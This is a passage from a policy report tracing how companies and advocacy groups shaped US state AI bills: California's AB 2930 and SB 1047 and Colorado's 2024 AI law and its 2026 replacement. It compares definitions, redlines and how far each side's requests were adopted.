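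Within two weeks Bauer-Kahan had proposed changing "controlling" to "substantial" throughout the bill. Committee staff wrote that several stakeholders thought "controlling" set too high a bar, while she did not want to cover algorithms too minor to alter a decision. The marketing test stayed for the time being, so careful marketing language would still have helped the employer in the example.

By late June the bill had dropped that test too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a version that covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. That version defined a substantial factor as anything "capable of altering the outcome". The 900 rejections would count under this wording, because the software's mark could change what happened to an applicant.

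The June version also contained language from the critics. In February Scherer had asked Connecticut to give people a "simple and actionable explanation" of each decision, covering its "principal factors, characteristics, logic" and anything else about the person that had led to it. AB 2930 now had the same wording, which is too distinctive to be a coincidence. The wording could easily have reached the bill through the April letter, which CDT had signed, although both texts could be based on an older one.

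Companies also won changes. Google asked for the bill's definition of discrimination to say "unlawful" instead of "unjustified", and the June version did. Committee staff attributed the change to concerns from businesses. But Scherer had already objected to the undefined word "unjustified" in Connecticut and had also proposed "unlawful discrimination" as the replacement. A researcher measuring preference attainment would count the change as a success for Google and could also count it as one for the civil-rights side. Google also proposed replacing "contributes to" with "results in", but that edit failed.

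The critics did not get everything they wanted either. The June version did not require independent auditors or give people a private right to sue. It let people opt out of automated decisions only when a decision rested "solely" on the software. The 900 applicants would therefore have received a notice and an explanation, but they could not have opted out, because a manager had approved each rejection.

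Most of the coalition moved to full support, and Consumer Reports cited the deletion of a loophole in the definition. But Workday changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", which Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* attributes to changes already made to the bill. Morse called it "disappointing" that the company could no longer support the bill. The new definition is the most likely reason, since it removed the limit that Workday had promoted across the country. But the bill had also gained the right to an explanation and a ban on using a tool until its owner had reduced any discrimination risk found in an assessment, and a software vendor might have disliked either.

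The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14, but the Senate Appropriations Committee then cut it back heavily, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it (Bloomberg Law, *California AI Bias Bill Faces More Intense Tech Opposition*, 2025). Lawmakers moved it to the inactive file about 15 minutes before adjourning on August 31, 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers*, 2024).

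The table applies the competing definitions to the employer whose manager approved 900 rejections.

| Definition | Source | Would it cover the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Developed and marketed to be "a controlling factor" | Washington; AB 2930 in February 2024 | Only if the vendor built and sold it to decide, or someone modified it to |
| The same test, but the factor must outweigh all others combined | New York | Less likely still |
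| Developed and marketed to be a "substantial factor" | AB 2930 in April 2024 | Still depends on the vendor or a later modification |
| A "substantial factor", with no marketing test | AB 2930 in June 2024 | Yes |
| "Makes, or assists in making" the decision | CDT's proposal for Connecticut | Yes, along with software that plays a much smaller part |

### What became of the other bills

None of the six bills became law. Washington's had one hearing, in January 2024, and legislators shelved it in favor of another AI bill, SB 5838, according to the PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' association. A Rhode Island committee set that state's bill aside for further study eight days after its introduction. The Illinois bill never left the Rules Committee, and New York's also failed. In 2024, Illinois did pass a different bill, HB 3773, which amended the state's civil-rights law to make certain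 uses of AI by employers a violation. That bill does not rely on Workday's definition.

Connecticut's bill got furthest. By late April 2024 it too had switched to "substantial factor", which the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) summarizes as a factor that assists in a decision and could alter its outcome. The state Senate passed the bill that month, but it stalled. A new version passed the Senate in May 2025 and died without a House vote, according to *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024, since updated) by the AI-auditing company BABL AI. In May 2026 Connecticut enacted a narrower law, SB 5. From October 2027, employers must give advance notice when they use a tool as a "substantial factor" in hiring and other job decisions, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

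Bills have mostly stopped using "controlling factor" since 2024. A 2025 Rhode Island bill used "substantial factor", and Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. One bill that kept "controlling factor" was Illinois's Preventing Algorithmic Discrimination Act of February 2025, which BillTrack50 (2025) listed as in committee that April. In California, Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018, covered systems that "assist or replace" human judgment. She held it back in September 2025 amid objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

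Workday therefore lost the argument over its definition, but it may not have lost overall. For most of this period, employers in these states had no new duties under any definition. Many other companies had opposed the bills from the start, and having no new duties suited them better than Workday's model would have.

### The competing templates

Unions and civil-rights groups have written templates too. Scherer's Connecticut proposal took its definition of an independent auditor from the model bill of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Under that definition, nobody who helped develop or use a tool, or who has a financial stake in a company that develops or uses it, may assess it. The Lawyers' Committee's model bill had slightly more matches than Workday's in the Brown and ACLU text comparison.

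The criteria in the Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* cover tools that assist in employment decisions as well as those that make them. Workers could demand a human review of any decision, and unions could test the tools for bias themselves. The union also warns its members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. It uses that label loosely, since Colorado is among the 11 but the same document recommends Colorado's SB 24-205 as an example of pro-worker legislation.

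CDT and its allies published their own Civil Rights Standards in December 2022. These call for independent audits before a tool is used and every year afterwards, a right to appeal, and joint responsibility for vendors and employers. Lawmakers adopted them only in part. *Regulating Robo-Bosses* (Scherer, 2024) reviewed the bills introduced in 2023 and found only three that required audits as broad as the Standards recommend.

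The Standards also apply to selection methods that use no software, such as interviews and paper tests. A law on that model would not need to define an automated tool, and the employer in the example would have the same duties whether the software or the manager had rejected the 900 applicants. None of the 2023 bills was that broad.

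## Why was Colorado's AI law rewritten before it took effect?

Colorado enacted the kind of bill that stalled in Connecticut and California. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the country's first broad law on AI in consequential decisions, on May 17, 2024. In May 2026, before any company had to comply with it, the legislature replaced it with a much narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

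Industry groups pressed for changes throughout those two years. The law was probably rewritten mainly because the governor, and soon the bill's own sponsor, accepted much of their complaint. But the new law differs from the industry's redlines in places. It drops duties that one large trade association had left in its redline, and it keeps a right of appeal that other business groups had tried to remove.

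### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) put duties on developers, the companies that make AI systems, and on deployers, the companies that use them. It covered any system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. As in California's AB 2930, the test was whether the AI's output was "capable of altering the outcome". The law would therefore have covered the employer with the 900 rejections.

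The law required both kinds of company to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. If a company met the law's other requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

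Those other requirements were the expensive ones. A deployer had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. It had to tell people about the system before a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that found its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

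The 900 rejected applicants would have received reasons and a chance to appeal, but they couldn't have sued under the law because only the attorney general could enforce it.

### The promise to change it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Polis ten days before he signed the bill, calling it rushed and asking him to veto it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Polis signed with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to The National Law Review.

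A week after Governor Polis signed the bill, 16 industry groups thanked him for his doubts about it. TechNet, CCIA, the Colorado Hospital Association and several associations of lenders and payment companies signed the letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The groups granted that the sponsors had made "some improvements" but said most of their concerns remained. They also argued that existing discrimination and employment law already protected Coloradans, whatever technology a company used.

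The letter also criticized how lawmakers had written the bill. The sponsors wanted Colorado's text to match Connecticut's SB 2, so Colorado groups had to follow the Connecticut amendments to see what changes would reach their own bill a week or two later. A company's request in Connecticut could therefore have changed Colorado's law without any letter on file in Denver. Connecticut's bill then died, leaving only Colorado with the text meant for both states.

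On June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter "to innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". Phil Weiser was the attorney general, who would enforce the law, and Robert Rodriguez was the state senator who had sponsored it. They promised to:

- narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones
- regulate developers and spare smaller companies that use AI inside someone else's software
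- replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations after the fact
- treat the right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general

The officials said they decided to revise the law because many "home grown businesses" had warned them that a broad definition and the disclosure duties would raise costs and lead to job losses. Officials seldom name the source of a change so plainly, and on the ladder of proof their statement ranks close to a drafter's confirmation. But it confirms only that businesses prompted the decision to revise, not which business asked for which words, and the wording wasn't final until two years later.

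The argument for rewriting the law rested on small firms, but large ones also stood to gain. A 26-member task force heard from TechNet, Amazon, Google and Salesforce in October 2024. One person quoted in The Colorado Sun's *Task force talks revisions to Colorado’s controversial artificial intelligence law* (2024) thought big companies, with "1,000 compliance people", could handle the existing law, while small ones were "existentially scared for their lives".

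### The competing redlines

By December 2024 each side had sent the task force its requests in writing. BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, marked up the whole law. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) replaced "capable of altering the outcome" with "alters the outcome". It limited the law to systems that someone had designed or modified to make consequential decisions, a test similar to the marketing test in Workday's "controlling factor" clause. It deleted the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, but kept the duty of reasonable care, the risk program, the yearly impact assessments and the appeal to a human.

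The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce submitted a joint redline, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), which redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. On December 20, Champoux presented the groups' main requests in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024). They wanted narrower definitions, a chance to fix violations before any penalty, and an end to mandatory self-reporting. They wanted the attorney general to see company documents only with reasonable cause to investigate. They also wanted to replace the right of appeal with a right to report concerns to the attorney general, as the officials' letter had promised. One of the first slides was about that letter, so by then the groups were using the officials' promise to argue for their redline.

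Thirteen labor, civil-rights and consumer groups, including the Colorado AFL-CIO, a local Teamsters union, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, pushed instead for a stronger law. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), they asked lawmakers to keep the broad definition, the assessments and the human appeal. They also asked lawmakers to ban discriminatory systems outright and let consumers sue.

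The coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, warned that many provisions industry wanted to cut were already compromises, and that if lawmakers reopened them, the coalition would push for changes in the other direction. For example, the slides noted that the original bill had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", while the enacted version protected only trade secrets and legally protected information, and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld something.

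The task force did not settle the dispute. Its February 2025 report listed four points everyone agreed on, four that needed work and seven that were far from consensus, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### Two failed attempts and a private working group

Rodriguez had a revised bill nearly ready in April 2025, while local technology leaders were campaigning to "Pause SB-205". The regular session ended without a deal, and Polis called a special session for August, partly to address the AI law. *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter published by the think tank TechFreedom, asked for a pause and "targeted improvements". Lawmakers could agree only on the pause, and moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

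In October 2025 Polis formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders. Lawmakers and staff from the governor's and attorney general's offices also took part, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). ArcaMax described the group as "by design, a small, cloistered group" that included the Colorado Chamber and prominent consumer groups. The working group published a proposal on March 17, 2026.

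The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that the legislature adopted this proposal "nearly verbatim", but Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the group's own members said it needed further work. The bill appeared on May 1. According to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), it passed in less than two weeks with few changes, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on May 14.

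The final law's wording is hard to trace to its sources. The requests of December 2024 are public, but the group that wrote the decisive draft met in private more than a year later. The best available test is to compare the final law with what each side had asked for.

### What changed, and who had wanted it

In the table, "business groups" means the three that submitted the joint redline, "officials" means the signers of the June 2024 letter, and "coalition" means the 13 labor, civil-rights and consumer groups. The last two columns show their positions in 2024. The new terms come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

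| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law | Who had asked for a change | Who had opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Substantial factor": helps make the decision and could alter it | "Materially influence": more than a minor factor, and affects the outcome | Business groups; BSA | Coalition |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Removed | Industry letter of May 2024, by implication; BSA left it in | Coalition, which wanted an outright ban |
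| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Required, with relief for small firms | Removed | Officials, in part; BSA left both in | Coalition, which wanted stricter assessments |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed | Business groups; BSA | Coalition, in general terms |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent to each person, with a description of the system | A posted notice or a link is enough | Officials, in part | Coalition, which wanted more detail |
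| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, and the AI's role | A description of the decision, and the AI's role | Unclear | Coalition |
| Appeal | Human review, if technically feasible | Human review by a trained person, if commercially reasonable | Business groups and officials, who wanted complaints to the attorney general instead | Coalition |
| Health-care bodies | Exempt for some AI recommendations | Mostly exempt, except in hiring and some financial aid | Unclear; the hospital association had objected to the 2024 bill | Coalition, which wanted fewer exemptions |
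| Banks | Exempt if their regulators' rules were as strict | No such exemption, but lenders can reuse federal notices | Coalition, in general terms | Unclear |
| Fixing violations | A defense for firms that found and fixed the problem themselves | 60 days to fix it after a notice, until 2030 | Business groups | Coalition, which wanted a narrower right |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Coalition, which wanted private lawsuits | No change made |

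The business groups won four of the five main requests that Champoux presented. Only the request to redirect appeals failed. The new law gives companies a chance to fix violations, ends self-reporting, narrows the trigger, and drops "algorithmic discrimination" as a legal term. It also removes the clause that let the attorney general demand a company's assessments without first suspecting a violation.

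The biggest cuts, to the duty of care and the impact assessments, are harder to attribute. BSA had kept both provisions, and removing them was not among the business groups' main requests. The closest match in 2024 is the officials' promise to replace proactive duties with investigations after the fact. The new law also leaves discrimination to existing statutes, as the 16 industry groups had argued it should. So the working group probably adopted a general industry argument and went further than the detailed redlines had. Someone in the group may also have asked for the cuts in private.

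Counting how many of the coalition's preferences became law can also overstate its success. The coalition had objected to the presumption of reasonable care and to the defenses that let companies escape liability. Their absence from the new law would count as a win, but they are gone because the law no longer includes the duty they qualified.

The change of trigger probably matters less than the loss of the assessments. Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score, and the loan officer says the applicant's income would have led to a refusal anyway. Under the 2024 wording, the score counted because it could have changed the result. Under the new wording, the lender can argue that the score made no difference. That argument may fail, because the new definition lists scoring, ranking and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome and lets the attorney general write rules on what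 counts. The employer with 900 rejections would almost certainly still be covered, but it would no longer have to check its software for bias beforehand.

Part of BSA's purpose test got into the law, but only for developers, who must give deployers documentation only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. An employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to screen résumés would probably have duties to the applicants, while the chatbot's maker would have none.

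Law firms disagreed about who had gained from the exemptions. Holland & Knight (2026) stressed new accommodations for health-care bodies, insurers, creditors and schools, while Consumer Finance Monitor stressed that federally regulated companies had lost their conditional exemptions. Both are right, since hospitals gained and banks lost. The rewrite also removed legal services from the list of covered decisions, and none of the main requests from 2024 explains why.

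### The lawsuit, Washington and the governor

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. It argued that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to intervene. Weiser's office agreed to hold off on enforcement, and he and xAI filed a joint motion to that effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the court's order to April 27 and calls it a temporary restraining order. Davis Wright Tremaine's fuller account, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), says a judge accepted the joint motion. The order barred enforcement of the 2024 law, and of any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

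xAI's lawsuit can't have produced the text of the new law, even though the law removed many of the provisions that xAI had attacked. The working group published its proposal in March, before xAI sued. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* (2026) shows that the proposal already had the "materially influence" test and replaced internal risk controls with notices to consumers. The lawsuit may have helped the bill pass so easily in May.

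Federal pressure began earlier and could well have influenced the March proposal. An executive order from President Trump directed legal challenges to "onerous" state AI laws, as part of a wider campaign against state regulation. The policy tracker MultiState wrote in *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* (2026) that preemption efforts pressured Colorado to show that a state working group could succeed. But Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised in June 2024 to narrow the law, seven months before Trump returned to office, so this pressure can't explain why the state decided to revise it.

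The governor's own doubts are the main remaining explanation besides industry lobbying, and the two are hard to separate. Polis objected to a "complex compliance regime" on the day he signed the law. That was before the 16 groups wrote to him, but after the U.S. Chamber had asked for a veto and industry had spent weeks sending letters to the sponsors. EPIC notes that he also publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. This suggests that he needed little persuading. A governor who liked the law could have let it start in February 2026 and waited to see whether the predicted harm to startups occurred. Industry's letters mattered as much as they did partly because Polis already agreed with them.

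### What consumer advocates won, and why some accepted the deal

The coalition's clearest success was preserving the appeal, which business groups and the state's three officials had all wanted to turn into a complaint to the attorney general. The new law keeps human review and defines it for the first time. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The manager with 12 seconds per application would fail the last two requirements. But the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and could claim that 900 careful reviews would not be commercially reasonable.

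Advocates also made gains on developer liability and rulemaking. The new law states that a developer can be liable under the state's anti-discrimination law when its tool materially influences a decision, but only for uses that it intended, marketed or contracted for. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer. Neither can use a contract to make the other cover liability for its own discrimination, so a developer can't pass that cost to an employer through its standard terms. The old law allowed the attorney general to write rules, and the new one requires rules on explanations and appeals by January 1, 2027. The coalition had asked lawmakers to keep the rulemaking power, while the 16 industry groups had complained about it.

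Some of the coalition's members welcomed the result. According to The Colorado Sun, Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, speaking for an alliance of labor and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step" and singled out the "path to hold developers accountable". EPIC, which had signed the coalition's letter, was less enthusiastic. It listed the safety and testing requirements that the bill removed and pointed out that many industries likely to use such tools were exempt.

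The coalition's weakening bargaining position helps explain why some members accepted the deal. In 2024 the coalition could refuse changes because the law would take effect if nobody agreed on one. Each delay weakened that threat, and the governor had shown that he would approve another. By the end of April 2026 the attorney general had agreed not to enforce the old law for the time being, so rejecting the bill would have meant defending a stronger law that nobody was applying. This is an inference from the sequence of events, but the consumer groups in the working group had taken part in the March proposal before xAI sued.

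Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people. He wants consumers to be able to sue, and has promised to make the legislature debate the law again. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

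## Which company requests changed California's SB 1047?

Company influence on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, is much better documented than in Colorado, where a private working group produced the decisive draft. Anthropic sent the Legislature a letter requesting 15 changes. Legislators amended the bill about three weeks later, and its author credited Anthropic by name. The amended bill included roughly half of what Anthropic wanted, along with several fixes that the bill's opponents had requested. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

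### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

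The bill applied only to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing power, so at first the bill would have covered models that nobody had built yet. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

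The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) put most of its duties on the developer. Before training a model, the developer had to be able to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and limiting its risks. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to file the protocol with a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 it also had to hire an outside auditor.

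For a first violation, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, even if no one had been hurt. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company promised to support the bill only if legislators made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

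Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules in advance. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety protocol, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought state officials who had never built an advanced AI model would probably do worse. It therefore wanted the bill to rely mostly on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurred. Each company would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would step in if the company had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it. If a catastrophe followed, a poor protocol would count against the company in court.

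This plan is weakest when a company doesn't believe in the risk. Anthropic said that such a company could choose not to guard against a catastrophe, "at their own peril", but the harm would fall mostly on the victims, who have no say in the choice. The plan also suited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic already had a protocol and called the burden reasonable, while rivals without one would have had to write their own.

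The table compares each request with the July 3 text and with the California Legislature's final version. The first six were Anthropic's main requests, and it called the other nine minor.

| Anthropic's request | July 3 text | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for any violation | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders for any violation | Partly adopted |
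| Count the protocol's quality in judging "reasonable care" | Only in suggested instructions for juries | One of four listed factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | New division writes guidance and changes thresholds | No division, but the agency changes thresholds, writes guidance and makes binding audit rules | Partly adopted |
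| Drop the rule on uniform public prices | Applies to developers and cloud companies | Removed | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on big cloud customers | Required | Required | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the protocol | Covers any breach of the safety duties and any dangerous model | Same | Refused |
| Expect less precise and repeatable tests | Specific tests set before training, in repeatable detail | General procedure before training, repeatable detail before release | Partly adopted |
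| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before the required assessment | Assessment comes before any use | Use for evaluation allowed first | Adopted |
| Remove perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Ordinary signed statement | Adopted |
| Exclude US military operations from "critical harm" and delete the catch-all | Neither | Neither, though duties yield to conflicting federal contracts | Refused |
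| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it | Filed with the division | Published, and also sent to the attorney general | Partly adopted |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Nearly the same duties as developers | Fewer duties, but contractors still can't silence or punish staff | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
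| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Courts can order deletion | Mentions neither | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

Legislators adopted four of Anthropic's 15 requests in full and seven in part, and refused four. Anthropic's preference attainment was 50% if a partial success counts as half, 27% if only full adoptions count, and 73% if any movement counts. Anthropic (2024) similarly wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely" outweighed the costs but was not certain, and it stopped short of endorsing the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows another round of amendments on August 22, so the final text is not quite the one Anthropic judged.

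### How strong the evidence of influence is

Wiener himself confirmed that company requests shaped the amendments. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted him as saying that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed" and that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". This is close to the strongest kind of evidence for the package as a whole, but it doesn't show who prompted each edit, and Anthropic was one of several parties asking for some of them.

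The $10 million floor for fine-tuning is the clearest match between a company's request and the bill. Anthropic had proposed that specific figure, and it was missing from the July text. A floor in dollars, which no agency could change, protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, which few startups could spend. If prices fell to a fifth of that level, the same work would cost $6 million, and without the floor many more firms could become "developers" with all of the bill's duties. Legislators left out the other half of Anthropic's formula, which would have raised the threshold for the most expensive models. On a $1 billion model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, ten times the bill's floor.

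The change in the standard of care is harder to attribute. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. In the July text, the only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care" is the usual test in negligence cases and means the care a sensible person would have taken in the same position. Anthropic had used "reasonable care" in its letter, but two other groups of critics had also complained that "reasonable assurance" was too vague.

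One factor for judging reasonable care in the final bill is whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The same words were in an earlier draft, in a passage on jury instructions that legislators deleted on July 3, almost three weeks before Anthropic wrote its letter. Anthropic may have persuaded legislators to make protocol quality count in court, but they seem to have reused their own language to do it.

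Legislators weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic wanted but gave it less than it wanted on court orders. Suppose a company trains a $100 million model and never writes a protocol. Under the July text, the attorney general could have sought $10 million immediately. Under the final text, the company would face that penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, although Anthropic had been willing to let the state act in this case. The July text also let a judge issue an order only after harm or in the face of imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition, so the attorney general could ask a judge to make the company write its protocol. Anthropic told Newsom that this left room for "overreach".

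Anthropic also got less than it wanted on state oversight. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division but gave most of its important powers to the Government Operations Agency, the existing agency that would have housed it. Anthropic had suggested giving that agency one power, to raise the thresholds so that the bill covered fewer models. The final bill let the agency move the computing thresholds either way and write binding rules for auditors. It also kept the July text's board to approve the agency's rules, expanding it from five members to nine. Legislators also moved the first mandatory audits up from 2028 to 2026, which Anthropic had not asked for.

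### What the bill's opponents wanted

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a 14-page letter on August 2. It argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce, and unnecessary because building weapons of mass destruction is already a crime. No amendment could have answered those objections. But the firm also listed specific drafting problems, and the final text fixed several of them:

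- It urged Wiener to reconsider the perjury rule, and legislators removed it.
- It pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down covered models they no longer controlled. The final text says "a covered model controlled by a developer".
- It warned that competitors could get confidential safety reports through a public records request. The final bill exempts protocols and audit reports from the Public Records Act.
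- It objected to a state advisory committee on open-source AI, and the committee disappeared along with the division.

By this measure, a firm that opposed the bill outright did fairly well. But nobody has confirmed that its letter caused any of these changes, and Anthropic and several trade associations had also objected to the perjury provision.

Some of the firm's other arguments were wrong. It said that at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold and that the bill would soon cover many startups. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three was made that way. It also said that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was only that some had raised that much from investors.

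Developers of open-source AI, who publish their models for others to download and change, had different worries. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote on August 8 that they supported the bill's goals but thought it would harm their community. They asked for a clearer meaning of "reasonable assurance", regular updates to the thresholds in consultation with open-source developers, and a broader definition of an open-source model. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" and deleted the definition instead of broadening it. The final bill required yearly updates to the thresholds and required the agency to consider the open-source community's views.

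Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download, was harder to satisfy. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a five-page letter in which the company said the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic duties on open-source providers. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The change to "reasonable care" and the narrower penalties addressed part of Meta's complaint, but developers were still responsible for what others did with their models.

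Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), these letters and Meta's said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them. Anthropic, which was friendlier to the bill, was the company that asked to narrow those protections.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, after the amendments, and proposed no edits. It argued that the risks concerned national security and that only the federal government had the expertise to handle them. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But it objected to enforcement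 by any state, so Wiener could have met the objection only by dropping the bill.

### Where the companies disagreed

Anthropic rejected OpenAI's position in a letter to Newsom dated the same day. It accepted that federal rules might be best in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time, because it thought serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years.

The deepest disagreement was over whether developers should be liable when someone else misuses their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared AI models to word processors, whose makers can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note. Anthropic agreed that a court should not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But it argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so should share liability if it was careless. In a letter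 published by CCIA (2024), a coalition of trade associations told the Assembly that the bill should instead hold "bad actors" accountable.

The bill left the original developer responsible for any copy of a model that others had fine-tuned below the threshold. In June, the Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies, which depends partly on whether a model's refusals survive retraining. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which they estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (short chunks of text). According to leaked figures that the staff thought might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

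This problem was far worse for Meta than for Anthropic. Anthropic sold access to its models without releasing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so it could control who fine-tuned them. Meta had released its weights and lacked that control. Raising the fine-tuning threshold, as Anthropic proposed, helped startups that modify other companies' models, but it also left the original developer answerable for more of the modified copies. This could also hurt startups, since many depended on free models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fears that the liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing them.

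Companies also disagreed about the Government Operations Agency's role. Anthropic had suggested the agency as a modest replacement for the new division. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade groups then cited the agency's new role as a reason for a veto.

### Did the amendments weaken the bill?

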